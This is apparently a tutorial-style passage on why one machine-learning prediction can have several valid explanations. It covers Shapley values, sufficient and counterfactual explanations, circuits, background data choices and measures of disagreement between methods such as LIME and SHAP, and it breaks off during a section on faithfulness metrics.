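# Explaining a machine-learning model with several explanations instead of one

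## Why one prediction can have several explanations

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to a set of examples. It takes an input, such as the details on a loan application, and returns a prediction, such as "will default". The function often contains millions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal why the model made a particular prediction. Researchers have therefore developed methods that produce explanations, which are short accounts of the parts of the input or the model that a prediction depends on.

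An explanation method usually returns one explanation, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that people treat it as authoritative in lending, healthcare and public services. Yet the same prediction often has several different explanations that meet the same standard, which is what multiplicity of explanations means here. Usage in the literature varies. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, use "explanation multiplicity" whenever several explanations of one case look equally plausible, while Hwang and colleagues use it only when a single method's results change after someone reruns the same modelling and explanation pipeline. A family of explanations is a set of alternatives that an analyst deliberately collects and studies together.

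### Four forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives every input feature (age, income, the length of the loan) a number for its contribution to the prediction. One widely used recipe is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and credit each feature with the change in the model's output when it arrives. Then average over all orders. For a model with $d$ features, feature $i$ receives

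$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\})-v(P_{\pi,i})\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs through the $d!$ possible orders, $P_{\pi,i}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values. The absent features need values too, and a set of reference examples, the background data, supplies them. The contributions add up to the gap between this prediction and the model's average output on the background data, a property that Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, take as a requirement for the attributions they study. SHAP is the software family that estimates Shapley values.

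A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the exact condition: every input that shares these values receives the same class, and removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee. A minimal set need not have the fewest features possible, so the same prediction may have one sufficient explanation with two features and another with five.

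A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would change the prediction. For example, the model would have approved a loan if the amount had been half as large. Ignatiev and colleagues also define a contrastive explanation, which is the set of features to change, without their new values. Changing these features can change the predicted class while all other features keep their actual values, and no smaller subset of them is enough.

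The remaining form of explanation is the circuit, a part of a neural network's internal connections said to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers look for circuits largely by ablation, in which they remove or replace the activity of one component and measure how the output changes. Circuits usually explain a behaviour across many inputs, whereas the other forms, as used here, explain one prediction at a time.

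### One prediction, explained in each form

Suppose a fire alarm has two smoke detectors, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The model outputs 1 (the alarm sounds) if at least one detector reads 1, and this time both do. Why did the alarm sound?

The obvious test is to remove one feature at a time, here by setting it to 0. Removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that neither detector contributed to the alarm.

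The Shapley value does better. Let the background data be the single input (0, 0), so that an absent feature has the value 0. There are two orders:

- Add $x_1$ and then $x_2$. The output rises from 0 to 1 when $x_1$ arrives and stays there, so $x_1$ receives 1 and $x_2$ receives 0.
- Add $x_2$ and then $x_1$. Now $x_2$ receives 1 and $x_1$ receives 0.

Each feature averages 1/2. There are two sufficient explanations, "$x_1$ is 1" and "$x_2$ is 1", since either fact alone guarantees the output. The only counterfactual sets both features to 0.

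The counterfactual has to change both features because the two sufficient explanations have no feature in common. In general, if a change leaves some sufficient explanation untouched, that explanation still guarantees the old output, so a successful change must include at least one feature from every sufficient explanation. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that overlap every sufficient explanation, and vice versa. A complete list of either kind therefore determines the complete list of the other, but a method that stops after the first explanation loses this information.

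Comparing this model with a second one makes it easier to see how much is missing. The second model outputs 1 only if $x_1$ AND $x_2$ are both 1, so it also outputs 1 for the input (1, 1).

| | $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | output stays 1 | output falls to 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Sufficient explanations | $x_1$ alone; $x_2$ alone | $x_1$ and $x_2$ together |
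| Smallest changes that flip the output | both features | $x_1$ alone; $x_2$ alone |

The two models have identical Shapley values, so a reader who has only those cannot tell whether silencing the alarm takes one change or two. A reader who has only one sufficient explanation of the OR model, "because $x_1$ is 1", may switch off the first detector and find the alarm still sounding. A reader who has only the counterfactual knows to switch off both detectors, but could easily conclude that the alarm needed both to sound, which is true of the other model.

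Different forms of explanation can also conflict on whether a feature matters at all. Ignatiev and colleagues analyse a model that outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), the output is 0. The only sufficient explanation is that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0, and changing either of them flips the output. The feature $x_1$ appears in neither kind of explanation. Yet with all eight possible inputs as background data, its Shapley value is 1/12, because the Shapley value averages over cases where $x_2$ and $x_3$ have other values, and $x_1$ affects the output in some of those cases.

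The OR pattern causes the same problem inside a network. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard case from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks shatter it together, and removing just one throw would not have saved it. A network can compute OR as $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) put such a gate into a toy language-model architecture, and none of the three automatic search methods in the study identified both of its inputs. The result also depends on the direction of the test, so two analysts who run different tests get different pictures of the same circuit. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), corrupting one input of an OR gate in an otherwise normal run has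 no effect, while restoring one input in an otherwise corrupted run brings the output back. The results are reversed for an AND gate.

### Where the differences come from

Explanations of one prediction can differ because of the explanation method, random sampling, the analyst's settings, the trained model, or real redundancy inside a single model. These causes need different responses, and only some of the variation is error.

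Random sampling is the clearest case of error. Exact Shapley values take too much computation when there are many features, so SHAP's general-purpose estimators work from samples. Suppose an estimator tried only one random order in the alarm example. It would give all the credit to either $x_1$ or $x_2$, with equal probability, when the correct answer is 1/2 each. Hwang and colleagues show this kind of variation in a credit model that refuses an applicant, Alice, a loan. One run of the explanation software ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run, with the same model and application, ranks her savings, checking account and credit history as the top three. More or better samples should reduce this variation. But more consistent results aren't always more accurate, since the study found that one way of condensing the background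 data made repeated runs agree more closely while sometimes moving them far from the result on the full data.

Explanations also depend on settings the analyst chooses. The software draws rows from the background data at random, but the analyst decides which population they come from, and Hwang and colleagues point out that different background distributions define different target values. With (0, 0) as background, each detector in the alarm example scores 1/2. With all four possible inputs as background, each scores 1/8, because the alarm would sound in three cases out of four anyway. Both results are exact, so more sampling would not reconcile them. Circuit research also involves such settings. Mueller notes that its methods often keep or drop a component according to an arbitrary threshold on the size of its effect. An analyst can discard a setting that does not suit the question, but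 when several are defensible, the explanation's dependence on the choice is worth reporting.

Explanation methods also disagree partly because they answer different questions. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports on a model with more than 200 features that predicts whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient. It compares SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour near the input, and with DiCE, which generates counterfactuals. DiCE ranked triage features highest, LIME the patient's chief complaint, and SHAP demographic features. The paper argues that counterfactual methods pick out features whose values are necessary for the prediction, while attribution methods tend to pick out features that are sufficient for it, so some disagreement is to be expected. Reports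 of such disagreement should state which question each method answers. This difference does not explain all the disagreement, because LIME and SHAP are both attribution methods and they disagreed on many features too. On two standard datasets about income and credit, changing features outside the top three also produced more counterfactuals than changing any feature in the top three, so a top-three ranking does not mean that those features decide the prediction.

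The source with the longest history is the choice of trained model, because a class of models often contains many that describe the data differently with about the same error. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one incident. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear equation. Breiman gave three such equations with errors within 1% of each other, and the first two share no variables. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions, each giving a different picture of the data with about the same test-set error.

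Later work has provided some evidence for the Rashomon effect, in which many different models are about equally accurate. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, considers the effect beyond doubt for a wide variety of datasets, but adds that it may be weaker where the data contain little noise. Rudin also notes that, for some kinds of model, computers can now list all the good ones (the Rashomon set), and rejects Breiman's claim that accurate models must generally be complex. For neural networks, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained sets of 100 models, varying one source of randomness in each set: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Attributions differed even between models of similar accuracy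 that gave the same class to the same input. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between lists of top features the most; on images, the effects of the three sources were harder to tell apart.

Suppose the two detectors in the alarm example agree in every training example. Then "$x_1$", "$x_2$", "$x_1$ OR $x_2$" and "$x_1$ AND $x_2$" all fit the data perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer one. An explanation of the model actually in use should be judged by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what that model computes, so explanations of the other three are irrelevant. Breiman wanted to understand the mechanism in nature that produced the data. For that purpose, the differences among the models are a finding, because they show that the data do not settle which feature matters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026)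 points out that this instability also affects whatever people do with an explanation, such as editing the model or advising someone on how to get a different decision.

Redundancy inside one model would remain even if every other source of variation disappeared. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a sentence where Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, three components called name-mover heads help to produce "Mary". The model's margin in favour of the right name is 2.57. Ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The backups become important only after the primary heads are removed, unlike the detectors in the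 alarm example, which are both active at once. In 2024 Mueller could cite cases of backup in large language models, but none where redundant components were active simultaneously. Both kinds of redundancy are part of the model, so an explanation that leaves them out is incomplete.

### Explanations that complement one another, and explanations that conflict

Beyond the technical reasons for multiple explanations, there is disagreement about whether to expect a single explanation at all. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trace this expectation partly to people's preference for accounts that unify scattered observations and reach a definite conclusion. They contrast it with explanatory pluralism, a position in the philosophy of science which holds that the world is too complex for one comprehensive explanation, and that several can coexist because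 they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, take a similar view of machine learning, using the parable of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Each explanation may reflect only a small part of the model, and distort it, so understanding the model may require several explanations, but they warn that too many can overwhelm the person who asked.

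Pluralism explains most of the alarm example, because the Shapley values, the sufficient explanations and the counterfactual answer different questions, and all of them are correct. It helps less when several explanations answer the same question. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but describe different computations. They trained a tiny network on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and tested every possible circuit in it. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly.

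Whether the 85 circuits conflict depends on what is claimed about each one. Every one of them can be enough to compute XOR, just as "$x_1$ is enough" and "$x_2$ is enough" are both true of the alarm. But two circuits that use different steps cannot both be how the network computes XOR. Similarly, if Alice's two lists each claim to name the three largest Shapley values against the same background population, at least one is wrong, barring ties. Even when explanations conflict, the conflict need not matter for every purpose. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They allow that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be content with any explanation that lets them do so.

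## Deciding which question the explanation must answer

A feature attribution condenses a whole function into a few numbers. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats such explanations as statistics of functions, much as a mean is a statistic of a list of incomes. Two attribution methods can both be calculated correctly and still give different results, just as the mean and median of one list usually differ. An analyst therefore needs to know which quantity each method computes and which quantity the decision requires.

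### What LIME, SHAP and gradient methods approximate

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common attribution methods share one recipe. Each takes the complicated model $f$, makes many altered copies of the input $x_0$, and finds the linear model $g$ that best matches $f$ on those copies. The weights of $g$ are the explanation:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

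Here $\xi$ is a random alteration drawn from the distribution $\mathcal Z$, called the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The methods differ only in their choice of neighbourhood and loss.

| Method | Altered copies of the input | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | vanishingly small random shifts | slopes of $f$ |
| SmoothGrad | larger random shifts | slopes of $f$ |
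| C-LIME | the same shifts as SmoothGrad | outputs of $f$ |
| Gradient × Input | whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | slopes of $f$ |
| Integrated Gradients | whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | slopes of $f$ |
| LIME | some features switched off, with most weight on copies close to the original | outputs of $f$ |
| KernelSHAP | some features switched off, with weights that yield Shapley values | outputs of $f$ |
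| Occlusion | features switched one at a time | outputs of $f$ |

Suppose a credit score equals 2 × income + savings, so an applicant with income 5 and savings 8 scores 18. The gradient is (2, 1), meaning that one more unit of income adds 2 points and one more unit of savings adds 1. If "switched off" means set to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion all return (10, 8), the points each feature adds compared with having none of it. Both explanations are exact, but income matters twice as much as savings according to the gradient and only slightly more according to the other three methods.

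Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model's own weights whenever the model is itself linear. For continuous data, this favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. Recovering the weights is a reasonable check on whether a method tracks the model at all, but it also favours explanations that give rates of change. For someone who wants to know where the 18 points came from, (10, 8) is a better explanation.

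By their "no free lunch" theorem, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood always fits badly in some other one, with an error at least as large as the distance between $f$ and the nearest linear model. The proof builds the second neighbourhood around a point where the explanation fails, and that point may not matter to anyone. The theorem is therefore a reason to specify the neighbourhood of interest rather than to give up on attributions.

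A benchmark's ranking of explanation methods also depends on how the evaluator chooses to alter the features. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from national statistics and tested how well each explanation method identified unimportant features. When they set those features to zero, the methods that switch off or scale features did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

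### Background data as part of the question

With background data in place of zeros, the Shapley value for a linear model has a simple form, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give as

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ the applicant's value and $\mu_i$ the background mean. Suppose that all applicants have mean income 2 and mean savings 4, while the applicants approved last year have means 4 and 3.

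| Background | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, means (2, 4) | 2 × (5 − 2) = 6 | 1 × (8 − 4) = 4 | 18 − 8 = 10 |
| Approved applicants, means (4, 3) | 2 × (5 − 4) = 2 | 1 × (8 − 3) = 5 | 18 − 11 = 7 |

Income is the top feature in the first row and savings is the top feature in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same. The first row shows why this person scores higher than the average applicant, and the second shows why they score higher than the average approved applicant.

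*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) recommends deliberately choosing the background, the set of inputs against which the explained input is contrasted. In one example, a model recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. The two features play identical roles in the model. Yet for an applicant who has both, the Shapley values are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, because 90% of the background applicants are male and only half are good lifters. These values correctly describe how the applicant stands out from the pool, but they are badly misleading as an audit for sex discrimination. A background that gives every combination of features equal weight produces a value of 0.375 for each feature.

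Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard an explanation's dependence on the background data as correct behaviour. They see a failure only when a researcher doesn't state the background or presents one result as canonical. Hwang and colleagues note that condensing the background with K-means clustering, a common way to save computation, can also change the question being answered. With a linear model, only each feature's background mean matters, but with a curved model or interacting features, the whole distribution matters.

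The contributions also depend on which output is being explained. Suppose the bank approves scores of 15 or more, and compare the applicant with a single reference person at (2, 4). For the score, the contributions are again 6 and 4. For the yes-or-no decision, they are 1/2 and 1/2, because raising income alone gives a score of 14, raising savings alone gives 12, and only raising both passes the threshold.

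### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Analysts must also decide how to fill in absent features when features are correlated. The interventional approach draws their values from the background data regardless of the values that stay fixed, while the conditional approach draws them only from cases that share those fixed values.

In a variant of Merrick and Taly's example, the model uses only sex and hires every man. Every good lifter in the background data is male. For a man who lifts well, the interventional values are 0.10 for sex and 0 for lifting. The conditional values are 0.05 each, because knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is male, so lifting gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

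Chen and colleagues argue that each approach is right for some purposes. A refused applicant needs an explanation that is "true to the model", or faithful, while a biologist who, like Breiman, wants to learn about nature needs one that is "true to the data".

They tested both cases. For loans, they trained a logistic regression on data from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than the conditional ranking did. This was almost certain to happen, since for a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change that comes from setting a feature to its mean. The biological test is more informative. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended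 on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values spread the credit across the group, and their ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes. Another way to get this benefit is to keep the same type of Shapley value but use a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

Each approach has a drawback. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional values require a further model of how the features are related, whereas interventional values require running the model on unrealistic inputs. The terms can also be confusing because papers use them differently. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends the "marginal" distribution, which Chen and colleagues call "interventional", for explaining a model, and reserves "interventional" for explanations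 based on a causal account of the world.

### What an attribution does not reveal about a flexible model

People often want to know something that none of these quantities measures: what would happen to the output if a feature changed? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attributions can be useless for this purpose. They consider a user who wants to know how the output responds as one feature moves within a set distance of its current value, and who sees only the attribution. The theorem has four conditions:

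- The method is complete: like Shapley values, its attributions add up to the gap between this output and the background average.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature is continuous, and some of the background data lies outside the set distance.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

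SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

The credit score illustrates the proof. With the reference person at (2, 4), income contributes 6, because 2 × income is 10 for the applicant and 4 for the reference person. A second model replaces 2 × income with a function that rises from 4 at income 2 to 11 at income 4, then falls by 1 for each further unit, so it is still 10 at income 5. By linearity, income's attribution depends on this function alone, and completeness fixes it at 10 − 4 = 6. Every complete and linear method therefore attributes 6 to income in both models, even though an extra unit of income raises the first score from 18 to 20 and lowers the second from 18 to 17.

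Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible under their conditions. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some model in the class has both. Suppose a user has to judge from the attribution whether the score rises or falls with income. Let specificity be the probability of accepting "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when "falls" is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then every rule for reading the attribution satisfies

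$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss that ignores the attribution already reaches 1, which is exactly what "no better than random guessing" means. The result covers recourse (whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome), the detection of spurious features (whether the output responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray), and any other question about how the output behaves near the input. It does not cover the question that a Shapley value answers by definition, which *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) describes as how far a feature's value shifted the prediction from the average.

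The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it doesn't establish how attributions perform on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and varied features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on the recourse and spurious-feature tasks in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, where the features were single pixels, all the methods were near chance.

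Their remedy is to define the task exactly and then query the model. In the credit example, one extra run at income 6 separates the two models. More generally, suppose the task is to detect whether moving one feature by up to $\delta$ ever changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit. According to the paper, $n$ random queries never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability

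$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, the paper gives a figure of roughly 20,000 queries for more than 90%. Direct querying therefore suits narrow questions, and it requires some limit on how abruptly the model's output can change.

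### Whether a family of attributions escapes the theorem

Adding more methods of the same type does not help. In the theorem's construction, every complete and linear method gives the feature the same attribution for a single misleading model. The methods do not disagree there, although Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Agreement among such methods is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond to a change.

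Varying the background helps a little. If the reference income is 4 instead of 2, income contributes 2 under the original score and −1 under the altered one, so using both backgrounds reveals the difference. But a third function could match the original at incomes 2, 4 and 5, yet peak at 10.5 at income 4.5 and be falling at 5. Each new reference point is in effect another query of the model, which rules out some models but leaves others. A query close to the applicant would be more useful.

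Explaining more inputs runs into a similar limit. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if, together with the prediction, it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data that the prediction alone would allow. For rich model classes, such as decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP values fail this test, even when the user has them for any finite number of inputs. Gradients also fail for differentiable functions with no limit on how fast the slope can change, because the slope can change sharply right next to the input. The test is strict because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. The paper leaves open whether many explanations could make some models improbable without ruling them out.

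Their results also show what a family of explanations would need to include to be more informative. A rule that guarantees the same class throughout a region, much like a sufficient explanation, is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. So is the nearest possible counterfactual, since every closer input must keep the original class. Most counterfactual software searches heuristically, so it cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest one. SHAP values also become informative once the user knows that the tree has a limited depth. The theorem therefore still applies to a family of complete and linear attributions, but it need not apply to one that adds guarantees, direct queries or known limits on the model.

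### Writing the question down

Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist begins with the output, the features and the background. The checklist and the choices above suggest the following procedure, to complete before running any explanation software.

1. Name the decision that the explanation will inform, such as advising an applicant or checking a model for discrimination.
2. State whether the explanation concerns the model in use or the process that produced the data.
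3. Fix the output (score, probability or final decision) and the features, including any that belong together as a group.
4. Name the comparison: which population or reference case, and whether to fill in absent features interventionally or conditionally.
5. If the question is about changes, state which features can change and how far.
6. For a question about changes, run the model on those changes. For a question about contributions, choose a method that computes the quantity described in steps 2 to 4, and list any other settings that would suit the decision equally well.

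For the credit applicant, one complete question might be "In the model now in use, how many points do income and savings each add to this person's score, compared with the average applicant approved last year?" The answer is 2 points for income and 5 for savings. Another might be "Would this person's score rise if income went from 5 to 6 and savings stayed the same?" The answer is yes, from 18 to 20, and finding it doesn't require attribution.

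If two methods still disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that they explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their backgrounds and how they treat absent features, and then measuring each method's approximation error. A difference counts as substantive disagreement only if it remains after all these checks.

One explanation is enough when the written question has a single exact answer, as both of these do. It is also enough when the model is simple enough to show in full, because anyone who has the formula 2 × income + savings can work out every contribution for any background. It may be enough when the explanation is only a lead that someone will test, as in debugging or exploratory analysis, where Günther and colleagues accept that an occasional misleading explanation does little harm. But a bank that has to account for a decision, and could defend either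 background population, should report both pairs of contributions (6 and 4, and 2 and 5), each with its comparison group.

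## Measuring how far explanation methods disagree

The raw numbers from two explanations of the same prediction are a poor guide to how far the methods disagree, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are on different scales. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, therefore began by asking users what counts as disagreement. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods in their daily work at three US companies. Of these, 88% almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 84% had often found that methods disagreed. The researchers recruited them largely through the companies' explainable-machine-learning groups, so these percentages describe committed users, not data scientists in general.

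Of the 25, 24 said that the values from different methods were not directly comparable. They compared the set of top features (84%), the direction of each top feature's effect (76%), the order of the top features (72%), and the relative order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score (64%).

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use only the top $k$ features of each explanation, ranked by the size of the attribution regardless of its sign. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the top-$k$ sets of explanations $a$ and $b$, and let $r(f)$ and $s(f)$ be the rank and sign that an explanation gives to feature $f$. Then

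$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement}=\frac{|\{f\in T_a\cap T_b:\ r_a(f)=r_b(f)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{sign agreement}=\frac{|\{f\in T_a\cap T_b:\ s_a(f)=s_b(f)\}|}{k}$$

Signed rank agreement counts only the shared features that match in both rank and sign. The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, apply to any set of features the user chooses, including all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

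Suppose a model predicts that a defendant is likely to reoffend. One method's top three features are age (+), prior crimes (+) and length of stay in jail (−), where the sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. Another method's top three are prior crimes (+), age (−) and the type of charge (+). Both lists include age and prior crimes, but in different positions, and only prior crimes has the same sign in both. The last two measures are applied here to all four features. If each method ranks the feature missing from its top three in fourth place, every feature's rank differs by one between the methods, and two of the six pairs of features change order.

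| Measure | Value in the example | Average for random rankings of $d$ features |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 2/3 | $k/d$ |
| Rank agreement | 0 | $1/d$ |
| Sign agreement | 1/3 | $k/2d$, if signs are random too |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | $1/2d$, if signs are random too |
| Rank correlation | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The same two explanations score from 0 to 2/3 depending on the measure, so "agreement" means little unless the analyst names the measure used. Krishna and colleagues treat any value below 0.75 (or a rank correlation below 0.5) as non-trivial disagreement, but a single threshold doesn't suit all six measures. When the top five of seven features are compared, two random rankings already have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71. Yet swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical top-five lists lowers rank agreement to 0.6, although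 most people would call those lists nearly the same. A softer variant in the study gives each shared feature partial credit, $1-|r_a(f)-r_b(f)|/k$. With this variant, the swapped lists score 0.92 and the example above scores 4/9.

Some studies instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of features that appear in either list. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applies it to the top 20 words or word fragments from five methods. For lists of equal length, a feature agreement of $F$ corresponds to a Jaccard index of $F/(2-F)$, so the example has a feature agreement of 2/3 but a Jaccard index of 1/2. Comparing results across studies therefore requires converting them to the same measure.

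The best measure is the one that matches how people will use the explanation. A bank that sends customers a letter giving three reasons for a refusal needs feature agreement at $k=3$. If the bank also tells them whether each factor counted for or against them, it needs sign agreement too. Rank correlation over all features would mostly reflect features left out of the letter.

### The original measurements

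Krishna and colleagues then applied the measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used four datasets. COMPAS has seven features describing criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 describing loan applicants. Of the other two, one contains news sentences and the other contains photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. For methods that sample at random, the team used enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so run-to-run variation should account for little of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues published the journal version in 2024, and later work on disagreement often builds on it.

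For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Averaging over defendants can hide such cases, so an analyst should look at the whole distribution of agreement scores. Disagreement was at least as strong on German Credit as on COMPAS, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

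The methods disagreed even more on the news sentences. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, compared with about 0.02 for random rankings. Feature agreement was higher for some related methods. It reached 0.61 for the gradient and Gradient × Input, while random lists would share about a quarter of their words.

On photographs, by contrast, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size may explain the difference. That is plausible, since a few large regions are easier to rank consistently than thousands of neighbouring pixels. But the study did not measure the same pair of methods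 on both regions and pixels, so it can't separate the effect of feature size from the effect of the methods.

Sarpong and Commey object that the most commonly reported disagreements, such as that between the gradient and KernelSHAP, are between methods that compute different quantities. The results on tabular data support this objection. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, while methods that measure rates of change disagreed with methods that measure contributions. The study is therefore good evidence that changing the method often changes the explanation, but weaker evidence that methods contradict each other about the same fact.

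### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Users may not make that distinction. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people (13 from universities and 12 from companies) pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS network. About half had also taken part in the interviews. The researchers chose pairs that disagreed, so the answers show how people handle disagreement, not how common it is.

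Participants who saw a disagreement could rely on either explanation or answer "it depends", which they did in 38% of cases. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- In 33% of cases, they considered one method better in general, because of its theory or because its paper was newer.
- In 32%, one explanation fitted their intuition better, for example because it gave weight to prior crimes.
- In 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP were the methods to use for tabular data, often without any further reason.

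Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and Gradient × Input in only 7%. Some gave familiarity as a reason for choosing SHAP. Only the answers based on intuition referred to the explanations on the screen, but intuition is a poor guide for finding out whether a model works in an unexpected way. An auditor who always keeps the more sensible-looking explanation will tend to discard the one that shows the model relying on something strange or unfair.

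The researchers also asked participants how they handled disagreement between explanation methods in their own work. Fourteen had encountered it. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five described no way of resolving it, and one wrote that there was "no clear answer to me". The other two proposed using a metric such as fidelity to the model.

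### Choosing the explanation with the best faithfulness score

Those two people had the most principled idea: score each explanation for faithfulness and keep the best. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether this works. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on five tabular datasets and explained them with Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, each with four choices of background data. They then ranked the explanations by three scores:

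- PGI, the "prediction gap on important features", is the average change in the model's output after small random changes to the top $k$ features. A larger change counts as more faithful.
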